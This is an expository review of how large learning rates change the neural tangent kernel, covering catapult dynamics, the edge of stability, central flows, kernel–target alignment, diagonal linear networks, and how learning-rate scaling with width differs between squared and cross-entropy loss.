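Physicists usually study a large but finite system by starting from the infinite one and adding corrections. Bahri and colleagues do this for wide networks in the lazy phase. The kernel's rate of change depends on a quantity that involves three inputs, whose own rate of change depends on one that involves four, and so on without end. The quantities with three and four inputs are of order 1/n and the next ones are of order 1/n², so dropping everything from five inputs upward leaves solvable equations. The kernel ends at its initial value plus a correction of order 1/n. Bahri and colleagues call this weak feature learning, and they call the kernel change caused by the catapult, which remains at large width, strong feature learning.

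The expansion relies on the errors shrinking. Above the critical rate, its leading term, the linearized output, grows as 2ᵗ after t steps in the worked case. Relative to this term, the first correction is about 4ᵗ/n, the second about 16ᵗ/n², and so on. Until about step 4, the corrections are small, and each is smaller than the one before. At step 5, 4ᵗ is about 1000, which is comparable to n, so all the corrections are about as large as the leading term and adding more of them does not improve the approximation.

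Lewkowycz and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition, such as water boiling. The kernel's final value stays constant as the learning rate η increases up to 2/λ, then starts to change. In the limit of large width, a plot of this value against η has a sharp corner at 2/λ. No Taylor series built from the flat part of the plot can predict the values beyond the corner.

### Several examples and quadratic models

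With many training examples, the error mode with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest, so after a few steps the error vector points almost entirely along the top eigenvector of the kernel. The labels soon become negligible next to the outputs. Lewkowycz and colleagues used these two facts to reduce the full problem to an approximate equation for the top eigenvalue,

λ′ ≈ λ + (η|ζ|²/n)(ηλ − 4),

where ζ is the average of the training inputs weighted by their errors. It has the same form as the exact equation for one example, and the same limits of 2/λ and 4/λ follow.

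The network in this derivation is linear in its input. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks*, extended the result to an approximation of a ReLU network. They kept the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which the linearized network drops, so their model is quadratic in the weights. Its second derivatives are fixed at their starting values, but its first derivatives, and therefore its kernel, can change. They proved that this model has the same three phases when trained on a single example. In the catapult phase, the loss climbs to at least order n(ηλ − 2)²/log n before returning to order 1.

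Their theorem for several examples assumes one-dimensional inputs. The kernel then has only two nonzero eigenvalues, one from the positive inputs and one from the negative. In their test case, the critical rates for these eigenvalues were 0.37 and 0.39. Below 0.37 the kernel hardly changed, between the two rates only the larger eigenvalue fell, and above 0.39 both fell. A catapult therefore changes only the unstable parts of the kernel, at least at first. The range of rates that produce a catapult does not vanish as the network widens, even though the network gets closer to its linearization near the starting weights.

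The second derivatives of these models never change, so the second-order term of the Taylor expansion is enough to produce a catapult. Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They proved for two classes of quadratic models that, at some learning rates above the critical value, the norm of the weights falls whenever the loss becomes large.

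Zhu and colleagues also compared the real network, the quadratic model and the linearized network on image, speech and text data. Below the critical rate, all three had nearly identical test losses. Above it, the linearized network diverged, while the other two converged and reached lower test losses than they had below the critical rate. On this evidence, the quadratic model is the smallest change to kernel theory that handles large learning rates, although it has no closed formula for the final prediction.

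The results above are for squared loss. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, proved that a catapult phase also exists for logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, but only on a dataset of two identical inputs with opposite labels. On this dataset, the output that minimizes the loss is finite. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, that output is infinite and the three phases no longer apply.

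### Measurements of the kernel in real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether the results for their small model also held in deep nonlinear networks. They trained the networks with squared loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the data, and used no momentum. They tracked the top eigenvalue of the empirical NTK over the first steps of training, estimating it on batches of a few hundred images.

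One network was fully connected, had three hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU units, and was trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Its critical learning rate was 6.25, so λ started at 0.32. The other was a Wide ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Its critical rate was 0.18, so λ started at about 11.

Below the critical rate, λ stayed constant in both networks, at the same value for every η. When η was between 2/λ and 4/λ, λ dropped below 2/η, and the loss rose and fell again in fewer than ten steps. The Wide ResNet departed slightly from the theory because its λ rose briefly before falling. A catapult does not require weight decay, and adding an L2 penalty of 0.0005 to the Wide ResNet left the early pattern much the same, apart from a slow downward drift in λ.

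λ ended below 2/η, but this is weak evidence for the theory because gradient descent can hardly settle anywhere else. The stronger evidence is that the kernel did not change at learning rates up to the predicted value, 2/λ, but did change above it, and that the change was over within a few steps. The predicted value had no free parameter that could be fitted to the data.

The upper limit fits the small model less well, since ReLU networks kept training at rates up to about 12/λ, three times the small model's limit. This was about 37 for the fully connected network and 1.1 for the Wide ResNet. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 12/λ worked for all their ReLU networks, while a network with the smooth tanh nonlinearity stopped training near 4/λ. The number 12 comes from the experiments and has no derivation. They suspected that ReLU has some further way of reducing curvature. In a toy ReLU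 network with a single example, rates above 12/λ permanently switched off the hidden units, so the output stayed at zero and the loss did not diverge.

In the same experiments, the best test accuracy often came from learning rates in the catapult phase, though that depended on how long each network trained.

### The return to a constant kernel

After a catapult, the errors are small again, and the small model predicts that the kernel will stop changing. In the worked case, λ falls from 2 to 0.14 in the first ten steps and by only another 0.02 after that. A network should then behave like a linearized network again, but with a different kernel.

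Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 MNIST images. They made two linearized copies, one from the initial weights and one from the weights after ten steps. Above the critical rate, the first copy diverged, but the second matched the real network's final accuracy for rates up to about 4/λ. In a separate experiment with two classes of digits, they found that the kernel changed less between step 50 and step 1000 in wider networks.

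A large learning rate can therefore break the match with the initial NTK while still leaving a network that kernel theory can describe. But the new kernel depends on the path the weights took, so no one can compute it from the architecture alone. The test also compared only accuracies. Between 4/λ and 12/λ, where ReLU networks still train, the second copy no longer matched the network's accuracy.

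### Repeated catapults in stochastic training

Full-batch gradient descent at a fixed learning rate typically produces one spike in the loss, but ordinary training curves often show many. In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that these spikes are catapults too.

They began with full-batch training on 128 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a five-layer fully connected network with a critical rate of 3.6 at a rate of 6, and a five-layer convolutional network with a critical rate of 4.5 at a rate of 8. They then split the loss into the part along the kernel's top five eigenvectors and the rest. The spike was entirely in the top five directions, while the rest of the loss fell almost without interruption. The loss recovers so quickly because the spike leaves most of what the network has learned untouched. By raising the learning rate after each catapult, they could set off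 another, and the network eventually trained at rates that would have made it diverge at the start.

In SGD, each batch has its own kernel and therefore its own critical learning rate, so a rate below the critical value for the whole training set can be above it for one batch. Zhu and colleagues tested this with batches of a single example. They chose a rate above the critical value for only one example, and the loss spiked only when that example came up. They then trained three networks in batches of 32 and looked at every step that raised the total loss. The learning rate was above the batch's critical rate in 97% of these steps for a shallow network, 96% for a five-layer fully connected network and 95% for a convolutional one. These percentages don't measure how often a step above the critical rate lowered the loss.

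More direct evidence comes from the kernel itself, whose top eigenvalue dropped at each spike and mostly rose or stayed level between spikes. Zhu and colleagues saw this in the fully connected and convolutional networks, a Wide ResNet and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

*Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) analyzes the small linear network, now with several inputs sᵢ, all labelled 0, and one random input per step. An input s multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλs², so the growth of the output depends on the average of log|1 − ηλs²| over the inputs. If this average is positive, a large spike is almost certain.

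In one example, η = 0.3 and λ = 4/3, and the input is 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. An SGD step on the first input multiplies the size of the output by 0.6, and a step on the second multiplies it by 2.6. The average logarithm is 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 2.6 ≈ 0.08, so the output grows in the long run until the kernel shrinks. Full-batch gradient descent on the same data would converge without a catapult, because its critical rate is 0.36. On other datasets, full-batch training has a catapult but SGD is not guaranteed to have one.

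If the average is negative but the learning rate is still above the critical value for the largest input, a large spike needs a run of unlucky draws. Its probability falls only as a power of the width, and the exponent can be small. In one of the paper's examples, the probability is still about 25% at a width of 10¹². A large fall in the kernel without a spike is exponentially unlikely, so in this model the network essentially leaves the kernel regime only through spikes. Real networks may well leave it in other ways, because the model has no weight decay, its labels are all zero and its inputs are single numbers.

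### Do catapults teach the network better features?

A smaller top eigenvalue shows that the kernel has changed, but not whether it has improved. Zhu and colleagues measured improvement with the average gradient outer product (AGOP). They computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to each training input, multiplied each gradient by its own transpose to form a matrix, and averaged the matrices. The AGOP shows which directions in input space the network responds to. They compared it with the true function's AGOP using cosine similarity, where 1 means a perfect match.

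On a synthetic task, smaller batches gave more catapults, better alignment and lower test loss:

| Batch size | Test loss | Alignment with the true function |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 (all the data) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Small batches also make training noisier, which could improve the result without any catapults. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiments with a learning rate twenty times smaller, low enough to avoid catapults, and batch size then made little difference. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, since lowering the learning rate also reduces the noise. Catapults helped less when the true function depended on every input direction, because there were no special directions to find. The true function for real images is unknown, so the comparison used a strong existing model in its place.

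Alignment also correlated with test performance across seven optimizers, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Alignment therefore seems to be a sign of good learning in general, and catapults are probably only one of several ways to produce it.

### Loss spikes in current models

It is uncertain whether catapults happen in the training of large language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists as an open problem whether the loss spikes in large training runs are catapults or have another cause.

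A loss spike in an Adam run is not by itself evidence that the kernel has changed, because Adam can produce spikes even when the curvature is constant. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows this on the function θ²/2, which has curvature 1 everywhere and on which plain gradient descent converges at any rate below 2. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. As training converges, the estimate shrinks and the effective learning rate grows until it crosses the stability limit, even if the nominal rate is far below 2. Because the curvature is constant, a fall in curvature cannot end the spike.

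*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) examines loss spikes in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Most of a spike's height came from a small number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model predicts) with losses above 100. Skipping these tokens removed the spikes but made the final training loss worse. A catapult would be expected to concentrate the error in a few places, because a few eigenvectors carry it, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Checking whether the kernel's top eigenvalue drops at each spike, as Zhu and colleagues did for small networks, would give better evidence of whether these spikes are catapults.

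Evidence suggests that engineers already manage catapults through learning-rate warmup, which starts with a small rate and raises it gradually. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) reports that sharpness falls in two ways during warmup. Some networks become flatter early in training on their own. In others, the rising rate crosses the stability limit and triggers an instability that lowers the sharpness, and this repeats as the rate keeps rising. A longer warmup makes each of these catapults milder, so the network can reach a higher final rate without diverging. The kernel can therefore change a great deal without a large spike in the loss.

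According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), the catapult mechanism alone cannot explain why very wide networks in standard parameterization stay stable at the large learning rates people use.

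## Can the kernel change even when training starts below the critical learning rate?

A catapult happens only if the learning rate at the start of training is above 2/λ, where λ is the kernel's top eigenvalue. Below that rate, the theory of very wide networks predicts that the kernel stays constant. But in networks of ordinary width, λ usually grows during training, so a learning rate that is stable at first can become unstable later.

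Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found this pattern in many kinds of network trained with full-batch gradient descent. They tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss). The sharpness tended to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hover there while the loss kept falling. They call the rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows the edge of stability.

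### Sharpness climbs to 2/η and stops

One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. At a learning rate η of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run but never reached 2/η = 600, so training stayed stable. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 partway through. The weights then began to swing along the direction of greatest curvature, each swing larger than the last, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing. Here the loss soon started falling again, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed near 200.

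Cohen and colleagues checked that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down by cutting the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

The effect is very large in standard architectures. In a VGG, a deep convolutional network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228 under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. The initial critical learning rate was about 0.32, but avoiding the edge of stability altogether would require a rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At 0.16, half the initial critical rate, the network finished training in 329 steps.

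Write S₀ for the initial sharpness and S_max for its peak under gradient flow. For many of the networks, though not for the Transformer, the learning rate then determines the path as follows:

- Below 2/S_max, gradient descent follows gradient flow throughout training.
- Between 2/S_max and 2/S₀, it follows gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, then continues at the edge of stability.
- Above 2/S₀, it is unstable from the first step, and a catapult can follow.

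For the VGG, the middle range of learning rates runs from 0.0009 to 0.32, which includes most rates anyone would use. Lowering the learning rate does not by itself keep a finite network near its initial kernel. At a rate of 0.16, the edge of stability keeps the sharpness near 12.5, about twice its starting value, whereas under gradient flow it grows about 350-fold.

### A fixed kernel has a fixed sharpness

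A linearized network cannot show progressive sharpening under squared loss. With L = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ², the Hessian is

Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ).

The first sum has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix Θ. In a linearized network, the first derivatives never change and the second derivatives are zero, so the sharpness equals λ at every step. If η is below 2/λ at the start, it stays below that threshold throughout training.

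In a real network, the second sum could raise the sharpness while the kernel stayed the same. But it shrinks along with the errors, and Cohen and colleagues found that the first sum usually dominates. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Kopitkov and Indelman tracked the kernel itself during full-batch training with squared loss and saw its top eigenvalue level off at 2/η. Progressive sharpening under squared loss is therefore a departure from the kernel regime, and it may be why the pooled network of Lee and colleagues departed from its linearization even in the base case.

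Under cross-entropy loss, the sharpness tracks the kernel less closely, because the first sum weights each example by a factor that goes to zero as the network's predictions become confident. Late in training, this weighting lowered the sharpness even though the kernel's top eigenvalue kept rising.

Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer and found that sharpness rose less in the wider ones. In NTK parameterization, the ratio S_max/S₀ fell as width increased, which is consistent with it tending to 1 in the infinite-width limit. The middle range of learning rates may therefore be narrow in a very wide network, but standard architectures on CIFAR-10 are far from that limit. Sharpness rose more in deeper networks and with larger training sets.

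### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) uses the third derivatives of the loss to explain why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. When the weights swing a distance z along the direction of greatest curvature, this adds about ½Sz² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. Because S varies with the weights, the added loss has its own gradient, ½z²∇S, so gradient descent also pushes the weights toward smaller S, and the push is stronger when the swing is larger.

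For a linearized network under squared loss, these third derivatives are zero, so nothing stops the swings from growing.

Let s be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a good approximation, each step changes z and s as follows:

z′ = −(1 + ηs) z and s′ = s + η(a − bz²/2).

The number a = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and b = |∇S|² measures how strongly the swings lower it.

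With η = 0.01, a = 100 and b = 20,000, the stability limit is 200. While the swings are tiny, the sharpness rises by 1 per step. When it reaches 210, each step reverses the swing and makes it 10% larger. At z = 0.1 the push from the swings exactly cancels the rise, and at z = 0.2 the sharpness falls by 3 per step. Once the sharpness is below 200, the swings shrink, the push fades, and the sharpness starts to climb again.

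At learning rates below 4/λ, the kernel in the small model of Lewkowycz and colleagues can only fall, so the catapult happens once. At the edge of stability, however, the sharpness keeps rising again. Cohen and colleagues suggested that this behavior might be an endless series of very small catapults.

Apart from the swings, gradient descent at the edge of stability closely follows a procedure that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness S at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved this assuming that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is unstable. In that case, the learning rate sets the speed of training and also limits which solutions it can reach.

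### Averaging out the oscillation

Usually several eigenvalues reach 2/η together, and the swings interact in complicated, often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by describing only the average path. With one unstable eigenvalue, their central flow is

dθ/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S], with σ² = 2a/b.

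It is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. The average squared swing, σ², takes the only value that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. In the numerical example above, σ² is 0.01, which matches the balance at z = 0.1. A more general version handles any number of unstable eigenvalues and reduces to gradient flow when there are none.

The derivation is informal, so the theory has to be judged by its predictions. When Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the real weights over the long run and predicted the size of the swings, while gradient flow moved further and further away. The theory covers only full-batch training, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining why the sharpness rises.

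In a central flow, the factor η at the front only sets the speed, so the learning rate can change the path only through the sharpness penalty. Researchers can therefore remove the penalty to study its effect on the kernel.

### The kernel turns toward the labels

Sharpness describes only the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied its eigenvectors. They measured how well the kernel fits the training labels y with the kernel–target alignment,

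yᵀΘy / (|y|² ‖Θ‖),

where ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Θ. The alignment is 1 if Θ is proportional to yyᵀ, which would make two images similar when their labels agree and opposite when they differ. If the kernel treated all images as unrelated, the alignment for 2,000 images would be about 0.02. They also measured the share of y that lies along each eigenvector. Since errors along the leading eigenvectors disappear first, training is faster when those eigenvectors carry most of y.

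The main experiment used a four-layer fully connected network, trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes labeled +1 and −1, with full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. Every run began from the same weights and stopped at roughly the same training loss, so the runs differed only in learning rate. At larger rates, the final alignment was higher and more of the label vector y lay along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. The same happened in a small vision transformer, two convolutional networks, and a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In a two-layer linear network, the relative sizes of the kernel's eigenvalues barely changed, so the kernel changed mostly through rotation of its eigenvectors.

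Most of the gain came in short bursts while the sharpness was falling. Adding up the intervals that Jiang and colleagues report gives these totals:

| Network | Steps with falling sharpness | Change in alignment | Steps with rising sharpness | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 12 | +0.057 | 36 | −0.015 |
| Vision transformer | 55 | +0.021 | 240 | −0.010 |
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 9 | +0.127 | 27 | +0.016 |

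These are brief stretches of single runs, and timing alone can't show that falling sharpness causes the alignment to rise. For a better test, Jiang and colleagues followed the central flow for the fully connected network, removed the sharpness penalty at three points, and continued from each with plain gradient flow. The alignment was lower each time than with the penalty on. Larger learning rates also gave higher alignment along the central flow, which has no swings. So the lasting effect of the swings on sharpness seems to be enough to change the kernel's alignment.

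Their explanation uses the two-layer linear network. If its weights start small, its kernel soon takes the approximate form

Θ ≈ c²G + vvᵀ,

where G is the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, c is the length of the output weights, and the vector v has one entry per training example. The network's outputs are cv. The term c²G depends on the labels only through its size. Once the network nearly fits its labels, v points along y, so vvᵀ is the part of the kernel that aligns with them. The alignment therefore grows with the ratio |v|²/c².

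The sharpness is approximately proportional to c², so limiting the sharpness also limits c. But the outputs cv still have to match y, so a smaller c requires a longer v. At the edge of stability, doubling the learning rate halves c² and doubles |v|², which makes the ratio |v|²/c² four times as large.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the ratio is higher after a period of falling sharpness than before it. While the sharpness is above 2/η and falling, c shrinks and v grows. v grows because of a term proportional to η², which gradient flow lacks and earlier analyses usually ignored. The proof assumes that one eigenvalue of G is much larger than the rest and that the loss ends each such period no higher than it began. For a two-layer ReLU network, they have only experiments, which show a similar jump in the corresponding ratio.

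The hidden layers of the fully connected network had only 64 to 128 units, so the results don't show how the rotation depends on width. A kernel that fits the training labels better also isn't necessarily better by other measures. In the linear network, kernel–target alignment jumped at the edge of stability, but the AGOP alignment that Zhu and colleagues used in their study of catapults did not rise noticeably.

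### A model in which the learning rate selects the solution

In a diagonal linear network, mathematicians can work out which solution training selects. The network has two weights, uₖ and vₖ, for each coordinate xₖ of the input, and its output is

f(x) = Σₖ βₖxₖ, with βₖ = uₖvₖ.

The output is linear in x, but the kernel Σₖ (uₖ² + vₖ²) xₖx′ₖ changes with the weights. When there are more coordinates than training examples, many choices of β fit the data perfectly. Gradient flow from large initial weights leads to the kernel solution, which has the smallest Σ βₖ² of these. Gradient flow from small initial weights of equal size leads to the one with the smallest Σ |βₖ|, which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients zero.

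*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a large learning rate can also move training toward a sparse solution, even from initial weights at which gradient flow would stay near the kernel solution. The proof relies on the stability condition that gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

A short calculation shows how this favours small Σ |βₖ|. Average the loss over the m training examples. At a perfect fit, the sharpness is then λ/m, which is at least the average entry of the kernel matrix. That average is Σₖ (uₖ² + vₖ²) x̄ₖ², where x̄ₖ is the mean of coordinate k over the training set. Since uₖ² + vₖ² is never less than 2|βₖ|, a stable solution must satisfy

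Σₖ x̄ₖ² |βₖ| ≤ 1/η.

So a larger learning rate puts a tighter limit on a weighted sum of absolute values.

For example, let the training inputs be (6, 4, 5) with label 6 and (4, 6, 5) with label 4. The sparse solution β = (1, 0, 0) and the kernel solution β = (5/6, −1/6, 1/3) both fit these examples. The lowest possible sharpness is 52 at the sparse solution and about 67 at the kernel solution. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.035 can settle only where the sharpness is below about 57, which rules out the kernel solution but not the sparse one.

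This argument works only if at least one input coordinate has a nonzero average over the training set. Otherwise, the left-hand side of the bound is zero and the bound rules nothing out.

### Step size or mini-batch noise?

Practitioners usually train with SGD, and the noise from its random batches also changes which solution training reaches. This noise could therefore explain effects that seem to come from a large learning rate, but it can't explain the main results above, because those runs used the whole training set at every step. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima*, proved a similar result for a two-layer linear network with one input and one output, where gradient descent with large steps and no noise reaches a solution with smaller weights and lower sharpness than gradient flow does. *Learning threshold neurons via the “edge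 of stability”* (2022) found that full-batch training of simplified two-layer networks fails to learn threshold-like neurons when the step size is below a sharp limit.

Noise can also affect training without large steps. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) studies the noise in continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small, and still finds that it helps.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, put both causes into one formula. If training converges, it ends close to the solution that gradient flow would have reached from smaller initial weights. For each coordinate, every step multiplies the square of this effective initial weight by

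|1 − η²g²|,

where g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to βₖ. As η goes to zero, the product of these factors goes to 1 and the result is ordinary gradient flow. With larger steps, the effective initial weights shrink, most of all for coordinates with large gradients. For random Gaussian inputs, the total shrinkage (on a log scale) is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

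Shrinkage doesn't always make the solution sparser, because the result also depends on how evenly the shrinkage is spread over the coordinates. Even and colleagues tested this with 20 training examples, 30 coordinates and a true solution that used only three of them. The inputs came from a distribution with mean zero, and the initial weights were small. Larger steps lowered the test loss of SGD with single-example batches but raised that of full-batch gradient descent.

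In full-batch training, the early gradients are large mainly on the three coordinates that matter. The effective initial weights on those coordinates therefore shrink most, which biases the final solution against using them. In SGD, single-example gradients are about equally large on every coordinate, so the weights shrink evenly, which has the same effect as starting from smaller weights. The learning rate changed the solution in both cases, but it moved the solution toward the sparse one only when the gradients were noisy.

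This is consistent with the 2022 theorem, which concerns off-centre inputs and initial weights large enough for kernel-like behaviour. But it means that a large learning rate favours sparse solutions only under certain conditions. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis of finite steps to diagonal networks with any number of layers.

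In real networks, the two causes are harder to separate. Under SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η or any other value calculable from the settings, but larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jastrzębski and colleagues removed the part of each SGD step that lay along the direction of greatest curvature. The sharpness then rose further than usual, which supports a role for oscillation even under SGD. Jiang and colleagues repeated their fully connected experiment with batches of 1,024 and 256 images, and larger learning rates again gave higher kernel–target alignment. They could not link the gains to periods of falling sharpness, because sharpness doesn't rise and fall in clear cycles under SGD. They also could not repeat the test of removing the sharpness penalty, because no one had yet derived a central flow for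 SGD.

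## Do large learning rates still break the match in very wide networks and under cross-entropy loss?

In standard parameterization, the critical learning rate 2/λ shrinks as 1/n as the width n grows, and infinite-width theory seems to allow only two outcomes. If the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, the hidden activations of a wide enough network barely change, so the network is in the kernel regime. If the learning rate shrinks more slowly, training diverges.

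Neither outcome matches what engineers see in practice. When they tune the learning rate separately at each width n, the best value often shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n, and the networks still train stably and learn features. From width 256 to width 16,384, the critical rate falls 64-fold, but a rate proportional to 1/√n falls only 8-fold. If such a rate equals the critical value at width 256, it is eight times the critical value at width 16,384.

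Haas and colleagues examined several explanations in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* and concluded that the outcome depends on the loss function. The theory holds under squared loss, but under cross-entropy the outputs can diverge while training stays stable.

### What one step does to each layer

A layer multiplies its incoming activations x by a weight matrix W. After some training, W has changed by ΔW and x by Δx, so the result has changed by

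ΔW x + W₀ Δx,

where W₀ is the initial matrix and x the current activations. Haas and colleagues call the first term the effective update, because it comes from the layer's own learning. The second is the propagating update, which passes on changes from earlier layers. Measuring only the total can mislead. In one of their language models, the activations after the last normalization layer changed by a similar amount at every width, but the layer's own weights contributed less and less as the width grew.

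Let x be the vector of n activations feeding the output layer, and let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One SGD step on a single example with learning rate η changes the output weights by −ηex, which changes the output on that example by −ηe|x|². Each activation is of order 1, so |x|² is about n and the output changes by about ηn. The change is this large because the weight update is parallel to x, so the n products of weight change and activation all have the same sign. If the update were unrelated to x, most of the products would cancel and the output would change by only about η√n.

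The error reaches the hidden layers through the output weights, which have size 1/√n. A unit in the second or a later hidden layer sums over n inputs, so its value moves by about η × (1/√n) × n = η√n. A unit in the first hidden layer sums over a fixed number of input features and moves by only about η/√n. For n = 10,000 and an error of about 1, the changes are roughly as follows:

| Learning rate | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
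|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

With a learning rate of 1/n, the output changes enough to fit a label while the features barely change, as in the kernel regime. Raising the rate to 1/√n lets the second hidden layer learn features, but the output then jumps by 100.

### Catapults and weak alignment do not explain the puzzle

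Haas and colleagues tested whether catapults, which allow a network to train above its critical rate, could account for the larger rates. They reworked the small linear network of Lewkowycz and colleagues in standard parameterization and found that if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, both the loss and the kernel grow in the first steps, except at a few finely tuned rates. In their simulations, the largest stable rate fell as 1/n.

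The upper learning-rate limits for catapults support the same conclusion. Both 4/λ and the 12/λ measured in ReLU networks exceed the critical rate by a fixed factor, whereas the ratio of 1/√n to 1/n grows with width. The analysis covers only squared loss, so catapults may still contribute under cross-entropy.

The other proposed explanation, from Everett and colleagues, was that weight updates stop aligning with the incoming activations over long training. The output would then change in proportion to η√n instead of ηn, which would account for the missing factor of √n. Haas and colleagues measured this alignment in transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It fell during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. They argue that the earlier measurements were misleading because they used the whole weight matrix, in which the random initial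 weights can outweigh the updates.

### Why cross-entropy tolerates diverging outputs

The loss affects the weights only through the error e. Under squared loss, e is the output minus the label, so a large output produces a large next step. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, training only the output weights on one example with label 1 and initial output 0 moves the output to 100 after the first step, −9,800 after the second and 970,300 after the third.

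Under cross-entropy, the error e is a probability minus a label, so its magnitude is at most 1. With two classes and both logits at 0, each class has probability ½. The first step raises the correct logit by 50 and lowers the other by 50. The wrong class now has probability of about exp(−100), so the network has memorized the example in one step, and the next step changes almost nothing. Another example may push the logits back, but no single step can move them by more than about ηn.

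A softmax on the output does not help by itself. When Haas and colleagues applied squared loss to the softmax probabilities, the best learning rate still fell as 1/n. The derivative of this loss contains the slope of the softmax, which vanishes when the logits are far apart, so a network that gives a wrong class a probability near 1 stops learning. In cross-entropy, the logarithm cancels this slope.

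They then worked out what happens under SGD in networks with at least two hidden layers when η is proportional to n^(−α) and the number of steps stays fixed as n goes to infinity.

| Exponent α | Squared loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Stable, and feature changes vanish | Stable, and feature changes vanish |
| Between ½ and 1 | Diverges | Outputs grow as n^(1−α), training is stable, and feature changes vanish |
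| ½ | Diverges | Outputs grow as √n, training is stable, and hidden layers after the first learn features |
| Below ½ | Diverges | Activations and gradients diverge |

Haas and colleagues call the range of α from ½ up to 1 controlled divergence. They argue heuristically that below ½, larger activations produce larger gradients, which enlarge the activations further, even when the error is bounded. A network with one hidden layer has no n × n weight matrix to blow up, so training stays stable down to α = 0.

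For α strictly between ½ and 1, the learning rate is far above 2/λ, the critical value for squared loss, but the hidden activations change by only about n^(½−α), which goes to zero as n grows. The relative changes in the hidden and output weights also go to zero, so the kernel's relative change should too. Under cross-entropy, a learning rate above 2/λ is therefore not enough to take the network out of the kernel regime.

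The outputs may still not match those of the linearized network. The second-order terms that linearization drops contribute about n^(3/2−2α) to the output, which goes to zero only if α is above ¾. When α is between ½ and ¾, the difference between the two networks' logits can grow without limit, but it is small relative to the logits themselves, so the predicted classes should mostly agree.

### Tests on image and language networks

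Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to width 16,384 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data. They also trained GPT-style language models with six transformer blocks, widths up to 4,096 and up to 1.4 billion parameters. At each width they looked for the best learning rate and the smallest one that made training fail.

With SGD and cross-entropy, both rates fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the network's width, in the language models and in fully connected networks with six or more layers. With squared loss, both fell as 1/n, and wider networks did not consistently reach a lower loss. When the learning rate η was proportional to 1/√n, the effective updates in each layer followed the predicted powers of n at widths of about 512 and above.

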